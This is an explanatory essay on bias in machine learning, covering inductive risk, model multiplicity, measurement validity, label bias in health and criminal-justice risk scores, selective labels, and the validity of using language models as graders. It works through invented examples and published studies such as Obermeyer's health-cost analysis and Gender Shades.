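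Developers can have good reasons for their choice, however. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of an early program for reading handwritten digits, which LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 and trained on zip codes from mail. They designed their neural network around two assumptions, which came from what they knew about images and not from the training examples. A detector for some small shape is likely to be useful all over an image, and a digit remains the same digit if it shifts slightly.

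### Why a biased estimate can be more accurate

Inductive bias differs from statistical bias because a correct assumption need not make an estimate wrong on average. But strong assumptions often increase statistical bias while making a model less sensitive to chance variation in the training data.

A standard formula makes this exact. Suppose that an outcome *y* equals a true value *f*(*x*) plus random noise, which averages zero and has variance σ². Let *g*(*x*) be the prediction of a model trained on a random sample, and let E stand for the average over samples and noise. Then

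E[(*y* − *g*(*x*))²] = (E[*g*(*x*)] − *f*(*x*))² + E[(*g*(*x*) − E[*g*(*x*)])²] + σ².

The first term on the right is the square of the statistical bias. The second is the variance, which measures how much the prediction would change if the developers drew a different sample. The third is the noise, which no model can remove. The formula comes from writing the error as the sum of the three deviations behind these terms and squaring it. The cross terms average to zero because deviations from an average cancel out and the noise in a new case is independent of the training sample.

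A biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. In an invented example, a college wants to predict whether students will finish a small course. The true completion rate is 60%, but only four students have taken the course so far. The college could use the rate among those four, which is right on average but varies widely by chance. Or it could use the college-wide rate of 70%, which is ten points too high but is based on so many students that chance hardly affects it.

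| Estimate | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate among the four past students | 0 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| College-wide rate | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Rate in the course, if it had had 100 students | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.24 | 0.2424 |

The college should therefore prefer the biased estimate while the course is new and drop it once enough students have taken the course. Developers face the same choice when they decide how many neighbours a nearest-neighbour program should use. A prediction based on five neighbours depends heavily on who happens to be in the records, while one based on fifty is steadier but draws on people who are less like the newcomer.

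The balance between bias and variance is less predictable in very large neural networks. These networks are flexible enough to fit their training data perfectly, which should make them unreliable on new cases, yet they often do well. Sterkenburg notes that theorists do not yet understand why. The formula still holds, but the old advice to keep models simple doesn't always follow from it.

Reducing overall error can also harm a particular group. The college-wide rate is too high for everybody in the small course, so an early warning system that used it would miss students there who needed help. If most of these students belonged to one ethnic group, the errors from a choice that was sound on average would fall on that group. More data on the group would reduce the problem. Until the data exist, the college has to choose between a larger error that could be in either direction and a smaller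 one that always disadvantages the same people.

### A stereotype that nobody wrote down

Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* describes a simple model that treats a group according to a stereotype, although the stereotype is not written into its code. Johnson imagines an engineer who wants a program to identify people who are good with computers and thinks age is relevant. The engineer takes a set of people whose ages are known and labels each of them "good" or "bad" with computers. The program uses the same nearest-neighbour procedure that sorted skis from snowboards, but places people on a single line from young to old.

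Johnson gives no figures, but twelve invented people can illustrate the procedure. Those labelled "good" with computers are 18, 23, 29, 34, 41 and 66 years old, and those labelled "bad" are 47, 63, 68, 71, 74 and 79. Jan, who is 70, applies for a job. The five people nearest in age are 71, 68, 66, 74 and 63. Four of them are labelled "bad" and one "good", so the program labels Jan "bad". For an applicant aged 27, the five nearest are 29, 23, 34, 18 and 41, all labelled "good", so the program labels the applicant "good".

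The program subtracts ages, finds the five smallest differences and counts labels, and it would do the same with any other numbers. No line of the code states that old people are bad with computers, yet the program treats applicants as though it contained that stereotype. An inspector who read the code would find nothing objectionable, and would have to look at the records or compare the program's answers for people of different ages to discover the pattern.

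Johnson describes three possible explanations for this pattern in the records. The engineer might have collected them at a library on a day when high-school students were teaching social media to residents of a home for the elderly. Or the person who labelled the examples might have been prejudiced and marked competent old people as "bad". Better data collection would solve either problem. In the third case, older people really are worse with computers on average, perhaps because society has given them fewer chances to learn. A careful random sample would then contain the same pattern.

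Even in the third case, the records are only part of the cause of the stereotype. The engineer chose age as the only feature, and the method assumes that people close in age are close in skill. If the program also considered how long each person had worked with computers, it might classify a retired programmer of 70 as skilled. The engineer can change the records, the feature and the assumption.

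### One kind of thing or two?

Johnson concludes that inductive and social bias belong to one natural kind, a category that exists in the world rather than a convenient label. The human visual system works well because its assumption about light holds outdoors. Similarly, a program that must predict things about present society will adopt assumptions that fit that society, including its stereotypes. Johnson thinks this will continue until people create a society that those assumptions no longer fit.

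The comparison between inductive and social bias explains, among other things, why deleting prejudiced statements from a program may change nothing. But each kind of bias can occur without the other. The Toronto school boards' alphabetical rule was socially biased, but it predicted nothing and drew no conclusion from evidence. The digit reader had a strong inductive bias but treated no social group worse. The nearest-neighbour assumption is the same for skis and job applicants, so explaining why it is objectionable only for job applicants requires mentioning what people owe each other.

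It is more accurate, then, to speak of two things, one of which often produces the other. Learning needs some inductive bias, but nobody has shown that it needs the particular one that counts Jan as incompetent. The need for bias therefore does not make complaints about bias futile.

### How sure is sure enough?

If every method needs assumptions, does it also need value judgments? Philosophers had argued about this in relation to science long before machine learning became common. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, recounts that philosophers used to separate the discovery of a hypothesis, where values might play a part, from its justification, which they reserved for reason and evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values belong in justification too. The argument has four premises:

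1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as scientists, not only as citizens or employees. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false conclusion or rejecting a true one. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson adapts Rudner's illustration: a manufacturer needs to be surer that a batch of buckles is sound if they are for seat belts than if they are for trousers. Similarly, if a program that detects human shapes is 75% accurate, people can tolerate its errors when it switches on office lights, but the same error rate would be deadly in a self-driving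 car.

Douglas later added that scientists have a duty not to be reckless or negligent about the consequences of error, because other people rely on them as authorities. Johnson thinks this applies even more to machine learning, because one program can affect far more people than one scientist's opinion can.

The threshold worked out earlier for student warnings expresses the fourth premise as a formula. With C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of a false negative, a model that minimizes expected cost flags a person when the probability of the outcome exceeds

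C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

As before, the threshold is 0.2 if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.5 if the two are equally bad. If a false alarm is four times as bad, as someone might say of jailing a person who would not have reoffended, the threshold rises to 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. A person with a probability of 0.4 is therefore flagged only in the first case, although the evidence is the same in all three.

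The formula assumes that the probabilities are right, that correct decisions do no harm, and that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it. Johnson reports Castro's objection that wrongly labelling a Black defendant as dangerous may do more harm than the same mistake about a white defendant, because Black Americans already bear more of the burdens of the criminal justice system.

### Can developers just report the probability?

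Jeffrey questioned the first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He is usually read as saying that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do.

This seems to suit machine learning well, since most models produce scores. The company behind COMPAS describes five steps for handling a case: assess the person, interpret the results, make a plan, carry it out and evaluate it. COMPAS is part of the first step. A judge could use the same score to refuse someone bail or to offer them help to avoid reoffending. These uses call for different thresholds, so it is unclear why the developers should choose one.

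Rudner had anticipated the reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 0.4 still accepts the hypothesis that 0.4 is the right degree of confidence, and this could also be mistaken. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not an act of accepting anything. That may be true of an ideal reasoner who simply has the confidence that the evidence supports, but human scientists are not like that, although Johnson allows that a computer might come closer. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, reaches Rudner's conclusion by a different argument. Advisers have to communicate their results to policy makers in some particular form, and Steele argues that for practical reasons this requires value judgments. Jeffrey may have had doubts too, according to an interpretation by Harvard and Winsberg that Sterkenburg mentions. They point out that Jeffrey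 saw "great difficulties" in the view that scientists should only report probabilities.

For machine learning, there is a more concrete answer: developers make choices long before there is a score to report.

One choice is the loss function, the formula that scores how bad each error is during training. Suppose that three past patients with identical records needed 1, 2 and 9 days of care, and a hospital wants a prediction for a fourth. If the loss is the square of the error, the best prediction is the mean, 4 days. If the loss is the absolute size of the error, the best prediction is the median, 2 days. Nothing in the data makes one loss more correct than the other. A hospital worried about running out of beds might choose a third formula, which penalizes underestimates more than overestimates and gives a higher prediction.

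The choice of features matters even when the output is a probability. If 90 of 100 defendants belong to a group with a reoffending rate of 20% and the other 10 to a group with a rate of 60%, a model that cannot distinguish the groups does best by assigning everyone 24%. With a feature that separates them, it can assign 20% to the first group and 60% to the second. Both sets of predictions match the observed frequencies, but the second is more informative, so accuracy is a reason to collect the feature. However, the feature might be expensive, or it might be a defendant's medical history, and accuracy alone is not enough to decide whether the improvement is worth the money or the intrusion.

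Developers also have to decide when to stop. They stop training when further rounds seem to bring little improvement, and they stop testing when they think the model is good enough to use. When they stop testing, they accept a hypothesis in Rudner's sense. Even a company that leaves every threshold to its customers has accepted the hypothesis that its scores are reliable enough to sell. Sterkenburg considers this a natural place for the argument from inductive risk, and Jeffrey's reply does not answer the argument here.

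But not every choice that the evidence leaves open is an ethical one. LeCun and colleagues used squared error to train the digit reader because their training method needed a loss function that changes smoothly, which a simple count of mistakes does not. Sterkenburg calls such decisions "epistemically unforced" because considerations of truth do not dictate them, but this one was a matter of convenience rather than politics. Some choices that look ethical may also have purely factual answers. Many philosophers think that developers need moral or practical values to decide how much accuracy to give up for a model that people can understand, but Buchholz disputes this for certain settings.

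Values enter into the making of a model, but they matter more in some choices than in others. How to weigh wrongful detentions against missed crimes is a serious moral question, whereas the choice of a network's initial parameters usually is not.

### Do values choose when the evidence is tied?

*Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning* (Dotan, 2020) goes further, using the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that values are essential for choosing between theories, whatever the subject and however capable the scientists. Epistemic values, such as accuracy, help people find the truth. Non-epistemic values include moral, political and practical aims.

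The argument starts from the claim that, without making assumptions, scientists cannot use expected accuracy to choose between hypotheses. They might then turn to other epistemic values, such as simplicity, but they would have to justify these without appealing to accuracy, and it is hard to see how. Non-epistemic values are then the natural candidates for guiding the choice.

Dotan's first step uses Wolpert's version of the theorem, which assigns equal weights. Sterkenburg points out that it doesn't need to, because the weaker result also shows that data without assumptions are not enough. The problem is in a later step of the argument. Developers can fill the gap with knowledge of the subject, as LeCun and colleagues did, and they can do so because they want accurate predictions. A sceptic might ask what justifies that knowledge, and then what justifies the justification. This is Hume's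 problem of how past experience can support any belief about the future. Moral values do not solve it, because a wish to treat old people fairly, for example, is not evidence that the future will resemble the past.

Johnson reaches a conclusion similar to Dotan's but starts from the work of the philosopher Longino. Kuhn, a historian of science, had listed accuracy, consistency, breadth, simplicity and fruitfulness as the marks of a good theory. Longino compared his list with one drawn from feminist work, which includes novelty, attention to differences between things, and usefulness for human needs. The lists conflict because a new theory that breaks with accepted theories is novel but not consistent with them. Longino argued that a preference for consistency is not politically neutral if the accepted theories helped to keep women invisible.

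One argument Johnson finds here is that people who choose between the lists must eventually appeal to social or political aims. Another is that a value like simplicity takes on a political character from its surroundings. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, research showed that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. The earlier researchers had preferred the simple assumption that humans have one kind of metabolism, and they had used male metabolism as the standard.

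The Ambien case is a good warning, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Johnson's. One can criticize the simple picture just for being false. Values may explain why nobody checked sooner, since researchers look hardest for the errors they worry about. Sterkenburg also objects that some methods have a justification that does not depend on any social setting. An engineer can justify using empirical risk minimization, for example, with a theorem.

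Both arguments are more convincing if one separates believing a model from using it. Values cannot make one of the four oatmeal rules more likely to be true, but someone who has to serve breakfast and can't test the bowls may reasonably act on the rule that would do the least harm if it were wrong.

### Equally accurate models that treat groups differently

Developers often face this kind of practical tie. Training a model several times with different settings or random starting points may produce versions that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that developers can therefore pursue aims such as fairness without giving up accuracy, but that if they select a model for accuracy alone, they may accidentally choose one that treats a group worse than necessary.

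Three invented models show what such a choice involves. Each is run on two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in each group have the outcome.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged in group A | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Wrongly flagged in group B | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Missed in group A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Missed in group B | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Total mistakes | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% | 85% |

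The three models are equally accurate, but Model 3 differs from the others when mistakes are weighted by how bad they are. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted error total is 60 for Models 1 and 2 and 90 for Model 3. If a false alarm is four times as bad, these totals are swapped. A college that uses flags to offer help would therefore avoid Model 3, while a court that uses them to detain people might choose it.

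Models 1 and 2 have the same cost either way and differ only in whom they wrongly flag. Model 1's false positive rate is 10% in group A and 30% in group B, while Model 2's is 20% in both. Anyone who prefers Model 2 must think that equality between the groups justifies five more false alarms in group A.

Whenever two models make the same number of mistakes on the same people, one can spare some of them only by making more mistakes on others. Those others, who may belong to the same group or a different one, are worse off than they would be under the other model.

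This work still gives the technical thesis some support. Searching for alternative models is an engineering task, and it can show that a company in a particular case could reduce a disparity without sacrificing accuracy, contrary to what many people assume. A better method might also produce a fourth model that makes fewer mistakes in both groups, and hardly anyone would need a theory of justice to prefer it.

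Once the developers have the best models they can find, though, the choice between them supports the normative thesis. Even calling two models tied requires a judgment about how large a difference to ignore. On a test with 200 people, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a model that scores 84% might be the better one. This matters in US law, which can require a business to replace a practice that burdens one group more if another would serve the business equally well and burden that group less. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) tries to define such an alternative mathematically, and concludes that a purely quantitative definition will not work and that the law also needs a standard of reasonableness.

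## What the data measure

The three models compared above made the same number of mistakes, where a mistake meant a disagreement with the label. This count is informative only if the labels are right. If the labels are wrong more often for one group than for another, a model can do well on every test and still mislead the people who use it.

Labels go wrong partly because institutions care about things they cannot simply record in a table. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses terms from the social sciences to describe what they do instead. A construct is an idea, such as teacher effectiveness or socioeconomic status, that nobody can observe directly. An operational definition states what to record in its place, and a label is the value recorded for one case. For the Ontario college, the construct was success and the operational definition was finishing on time.

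Bias can enter when people choose the definition or when they apply it. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the second with Universal Credit, a UK benefit that depends on monthly income. The system added up the wages a claimant received within a one-month window. If someone was paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in one window. The system then took their monthly wage to be £2,000 and paid them too little benefit.

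Errors of this kind do not always cancel out. On dating websites, for example, both sexes overstate their height, and men do so more often and by a larger amount. Collecting more profiles would make the average for each sex more precise, but both averages would remain too high, especially the men's.

### Reliability and validity

One of the two kinds of check Jacobs and Wallach recommend is for reliability, which is whether a measure gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. The usual test is to measure the same people again. Many US school districts rate teachers with "value-added" models, which infer effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability rarely changes that much in a year, so the score probably reflected something else.

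Construct validity is the degree to which a measured quantity represents the concept it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects.

| Aspect | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | With income as the measure of social status, a chief executive ranks above a barista |
| Content | Does the definition cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Income leaves out wealth, so a rich artist who earns little ranks too low |
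| Convergent | Do the results agree with sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher with excellent reviews got a low value-added score |
| Discriminant | Do the results track something they should not? | A measure of status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive | Do the results predict related facts that the definition leaves out? | Height should partly predict weight |
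| Hypothesis | Do the results support what researchers know about the construct? | People with lower status tend to have worse health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the results, and is it acceptable? | A kitchen counter fitted to standing height is no use to someone in a wheelchair |

Testing a model on held-out data cannot replace these checks, because a model that predicts arrests well will pass even if arrests are a poor measure of crime. Convergent validity can mislead in a similar way. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that count arrests, but that agreement would not show that any of them measures crime.

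### A health program that predicted cost

US health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because the programs are expensive, health systems use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such software scores roughly 200 million Americans a year. In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a study of one of the most widely used products. They used a large academic hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

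The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the program, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial product works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its target variable, its scores and the patients' later health records, so they could compare patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

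The software did not use race as an input. The disparity came from the target variable, which was the total cost of a patient's care over the following year. The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average, so even a perfect prediction of cost would have understated how sick they were. Because all the patients had insurance, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that other barriers explain the gap, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

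To show the size of the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known result, but it doesn't predict what better software could do, because the simulation used health records from the year after the scores were produced and never replaced a White patient with a sicker White patient.

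Obermeyer and colleagues came closer to a real alternative in another experiment, in which they trained three new models that differed only in their target variable. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
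| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. Doctors had corrected little of the disparity. The patients who joined the program were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

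Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Keeping the inputs and the training process, the researchers and the company replaced cost with an index combining cost and health. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, and the researchers and the company began working on an improved version for future release.

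According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), New York regulators responded within days by telling UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sells the software, to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. The company replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". A later federal rule, in the Federal Register (2024), addresses discrimination through software that supports decisions about patients. According to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, the rule requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify their uses of such tools, but changes at the health department have made enforcement uncertain. The cost software did not use race as an input, so providers who checked only for that would have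 found nothing wrong.

### What kind of repair was it?

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "label biases are fixable", and in one sense the repair was technical. It needed no new statistical method, and the company could keep most of what it had built. Engineers can also automate part of the diagnosis. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method, AEquity, that identified the less biased target from the records of only 1,024 patients. But someone first had to propose the alternatives to total cost, such as chronic conditions, that AEquity compared.

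UnitedHealth's reply shows why a conceptual step was also necessary. The software worked as a predictor of cost, so a critic could fault it only by arguing that the care programs were meant for sick people rather than expensive ones. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice, since the programs are partly meant to save money. But they point out that the programs save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and increase spending on some other kinds of care. Total cost was therefore a doubtful target even for a hospital that cared only about its budget.

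*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed conventional tests of validity, because cost reliably measures how much care people use, and that cost failed on ethical grounds. This is true if the construct is the use of care, but the conventional tests work well if the construct is need. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the software failed on discriminant validity, because its scores reflected access to care, and on predictive validity, because patients with equal scores were not equally healthy. Deciding that the program ought to serve need was an ethical judgment, but once someone had made it, ordinary measurement was enough to expose the error.

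The new target, a count of chronic conditions, depends on diagnoses, and people who have trouble seeing a doctor receive fewer of them. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* raises this problem for payments to US health insurers, where estimates based on diagnoses will probably understate the disparity if doctors underdiagnose minority patients. The 84% reduction may therefore be overstated, because the measure used to calculate it has some of the fault it was supposed to correct.

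### Arrest as a measure of crime

The developers of COMPAS defined reoffending as a new arrest for a misdemeanor or felony within two years. But police do not catch everyone who commits a crime, and some of the people they arrest are innocent. The rates of these errors also differ between groups, which is a worse problem because arrests might still rank people fairly well by risk if the errors were equally common everywhere.

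In a hypothetical city, 20% of the people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime within two years. Police arrest half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second, so the arrest rates are 10% and 5%. Chance could hide this difference in records on a hundred people from each neighbourhood, but with a million from each, a model would estimate both arrest rates almost exactly and rate the first neighbourhood twice as dangerous. More data reduce the variance of an estimate, but they do not bring it closer to the crime rate if they record arrests.

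Arrests also do not always err in the same direction. Ample evidence shows that US racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where police choose whom to watch. Some researchers recommend arrests for violent crime as the least biased measure available. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using police reports from 16 US states for 2007 to 2016. They included only incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. The reports covered about 9,000 murders, 103,000 rapes, 101,000 robberies and 3.3 million assaults.

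Within states, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested White offenders at higher rates, mainly because arrest rates were lower where a larger share of offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into less serious violent crimes against Black victims, and that Black communities with a history of mistreatment may cooperate less with the police. Their data include only crimes known to the police, so the true rates could differ. A developer who assumed that arrest data exaggerate Black offending and corrected them all by a single factor would make some of the errors worse.

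Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that another natural remedy, giving the model more facts about each person, can make the problem worse. Suppose Ann and Beth each have two past arrests. Ann lives where half of all offences lead to an arrest, so she has probably committed about four. Beth lives where a quarter do, so she has probably committed about eight. Suppose also that people's rate of offending tends to move halfway back towards the local average, which is four offences in both places.

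| | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Share of offences that lead to arrest | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probable past offences | 4 | 8 |
| Expected future offences | 4 | 6 |
| Expected future arrests | 2 | 1.5 |

A model that uses where they live will correctly predict more arrests for Ann. If a judge reads this as a prediction of crime, Ann will look more dangerous than Beth, when the reverse is true. A model that uses only their past arrests will rate them the same, which is also wrong but less so.

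The theorem behind this example compares a simple model, which predicts the recorded outcome from some features *X*, with a complex one that also uses *Z*. If, among people with the same *X*, the complex model's predictions tend to fall as the true outcome rises, the simple model has the smaller average squared error on the true outcome. When the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by independent random noise, the usual advice holds and extra information generally helps. Developers can rarely check which case they are in because they lack data on the true outcome, so they have to rely on a theory of how arrests come about.

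The health data include both cost and illness, so researchers can check models that predict cost against patients' actual illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two such models on an artificial version of the data, made to protect patients' privacy. One used all 150 available features, while the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic facts such as race and age. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients, however many places the program had. Leaving out those features therefore partly made up for cost being a bad target.

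Taking race into account can sometimes correct for bias in the data. Many medical programs use family history to predict disease, but these records are less complete for Black patients, so "no family history" is weaker evidence that they are at low risk. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compares a program that ignored race with one that took it into account. The program that ignored race underestimated Black patients' risk. Including race raised the Black share of the half of patients rated higher-risk from 66.1% to 74.4%.

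### Outcomes that nobody observed

Defendants detained before trial have little chance to commit a new crime outside jail or miss a court date, so records don't show what they would have done if released. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which a past decision determines whose outcomes anyone observes. Similarly, a bank sees repayments only from people who received loans, and *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that child-welfare agencies may learn certain outcomes only for the families they investigate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge may set bail that some defendants pay and others don't, so which outcomes are missing can depend on wealth as well as on the judge's decision.

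In a hypothetical example, 200 defendants look identical in the records. The judge notices that 100 of them have relatives in court who promise to help, and releases only those. Ten of the 100 reoffend. A model trained on these outcomes would give all 200 defendants a 10% risk. If 40 of the other 100 would also have reoffended after release, the true rate is 25%, and a court that relied on the model and released everyone would see 50 people reoffend instead of the expected 20. Testing would not reveal the mistake, because the test data also come only from released defendants. Ten more years of records would not reveal it either if judges kept deciding in the same way.

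The missing outcomes can lead a model to reverse the decision-maker's prejudice instead of repeating it. Suppose a bank demands more from minority applicants and lends only to the safest of them. Minority borrowers will then repay unusually well, and a model trained on borrowers may rate minority applicants too favourably. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) finds that the model will instead repeat the bank's prejudice if it learns to predict the banker's decision rather than repayment, or if developers record everyone the bank refused as having defaulted.

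Statisticians usually correct for people missing from a sample by giving more weight to the observed cases that resemble them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this often fails when decisions determine whose outcomes are observed, even if the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. If judges always detain a certain kind of defendant, there are no released defendants of that kind to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' judgment as a label where experts consistently agree. This helps if the experts agree because they are right, but the labels would also reproduce any prejudice they all share.

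It is also possible to calculate how much the missing outcomes could matter. Of the 100 detained defendants in the example, anywhere from none to all might have reoffended, so the rate for the whole group lies between 10/200 and 110/200, or 5% and 55%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) applies this reasoning to the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. It measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness by how similar the groups' selection rates are. Without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing, its method can sometimes show that an existing algorithm can be improved, and construct another that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. When the limits are too wide to show whether such an improvement is possible, a court has to observe more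 outcomes or rely on an assumption that its records cannot test.

### Two kinds of good sample

A sample that mirrors the population may be a poor guide to its smaller groups, although people often say that training data should be representative. Suppose that 90% of a population belongs to group A and 10% to group B, and that 20% of A and 40% of B have a disease. Researchers can afford to examine 1,000 people. The standard error in the table is the typical size of the error due to chance.

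| | Sample that mirrors the population | Sample equally reliable for each group |
|---|---|---|
| People from A | 900 | 400 |
| People from B | 100 | 600 |
| Standard error for A | 1.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Standard error for B | 4.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Expected disease rate in the sample | 22% | 32% |

The first sample gives the right rate for the whole population, 22%, but its estimate for B is nearly four times as uncertain as its estimate for A. The second is equally reliable for both groups, but its overall rate is ten points too high. Researchers can correct the overall rate by weighting A's result at 90% and B's at 10%. The corrected figure has a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 1.3 for the first sample, so making the group estimates equally reliable makes the estimate for the whole population somewhat less precise. Statistics can describe this trade-off exactly, but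 cannot determine how much precision about everyone a hospital should give up to know more about a minority.

Test data can hide a program's errors on groups they underrepresent. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru examined three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. Standard test sets consisted mostly of photographs of lighter-skinned people. If darker-skinned women make up 5% of a test set, a program that misclassifies a third of them loses less than two percentage points of overall accuracy. They therefore built a more balanced set of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs' error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

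In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar and colleagues changed the skin colour in photographs and found that skin colour by itself did not drive the errors. They were testing the obvious explanation, that the programs had been trained on too few dark faces. Their evidence pointed instead to differences in the shape of lips, eyes and cheeks, and eye and lip makeup strongly predicted the answer "female". Developers at the time often trained such programs on photographs of celebrities. If the women in those photographs usually wear makeup, a program can learn to recognize makeup instead of women, and then fail on politicians who wear less of it. Adding more dark-skinned celebrities would not correct this, though it would make the sample look more representative.

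Publicity reduced the errors of the companies that the first study named. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three had released new versions that made far fewer mistakes about darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, misclassified 31% and 23% of them. In 2022 Microsoft, one of the original three, announced that it would withdraw the feature that guessed a person's gender. Even a perfect score on this test would show only that a program's guesses matched the labels that someone had given the faces. Jacobs and Wallach warn that inferring traits such as gender from other data is likely to cause harm, and prefer to let people describe themselves.

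### Language models as judges

Researchers now apply the same ideas to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats the grading model as a measuring instrument and examines it with Jacobs and Wallach's framework.

Suppose a company wants to know which of two chatbots gives more helpful answers. The construct is helpfulness, the operational definition is a grader's score out of ten, and the label is the score each answer receives. A grader that gives the same answer a 5 today and an 8 tomorrow is unreliable, although averaging many scores may help. Averaging will not correct a grader that adds a point to every long answer, so the company may choose the chatbot that writes more. Such a score lacks discriminant validity because it partly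 measures length. A second grader might agree with the first only because it also scores long answers higher, just as two risk tools might agree because both count arrests.

Useful checks based on the framework include grading the same answer twice, lengthening an answer without improving it, and comparing the scores with what users manage to do with the advice. The framework does not define helpfulness. A short answer that gives a student the solution and a longer one that teaches the method may both be helpful, and readers can't tell from a single score which of them the company decided to reward.

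### Is this just ordinary science?

Nearly everything in this section is standard in the social sciences. Jacobs and Wallach expect that readers from those fields may "wonder why we chose to write this paper", and explain that many computer scientists have never heard of these ideas. An engineer could reasonably conclude that the remedy is a course in measurement, not philosophy. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the bias in the health software by comparing averages, and doctors did not need philosophy to distinguish how sick patients are from how much their care costs. The developers of Universal Credit could have found their error by running the calculation with different starting dates.

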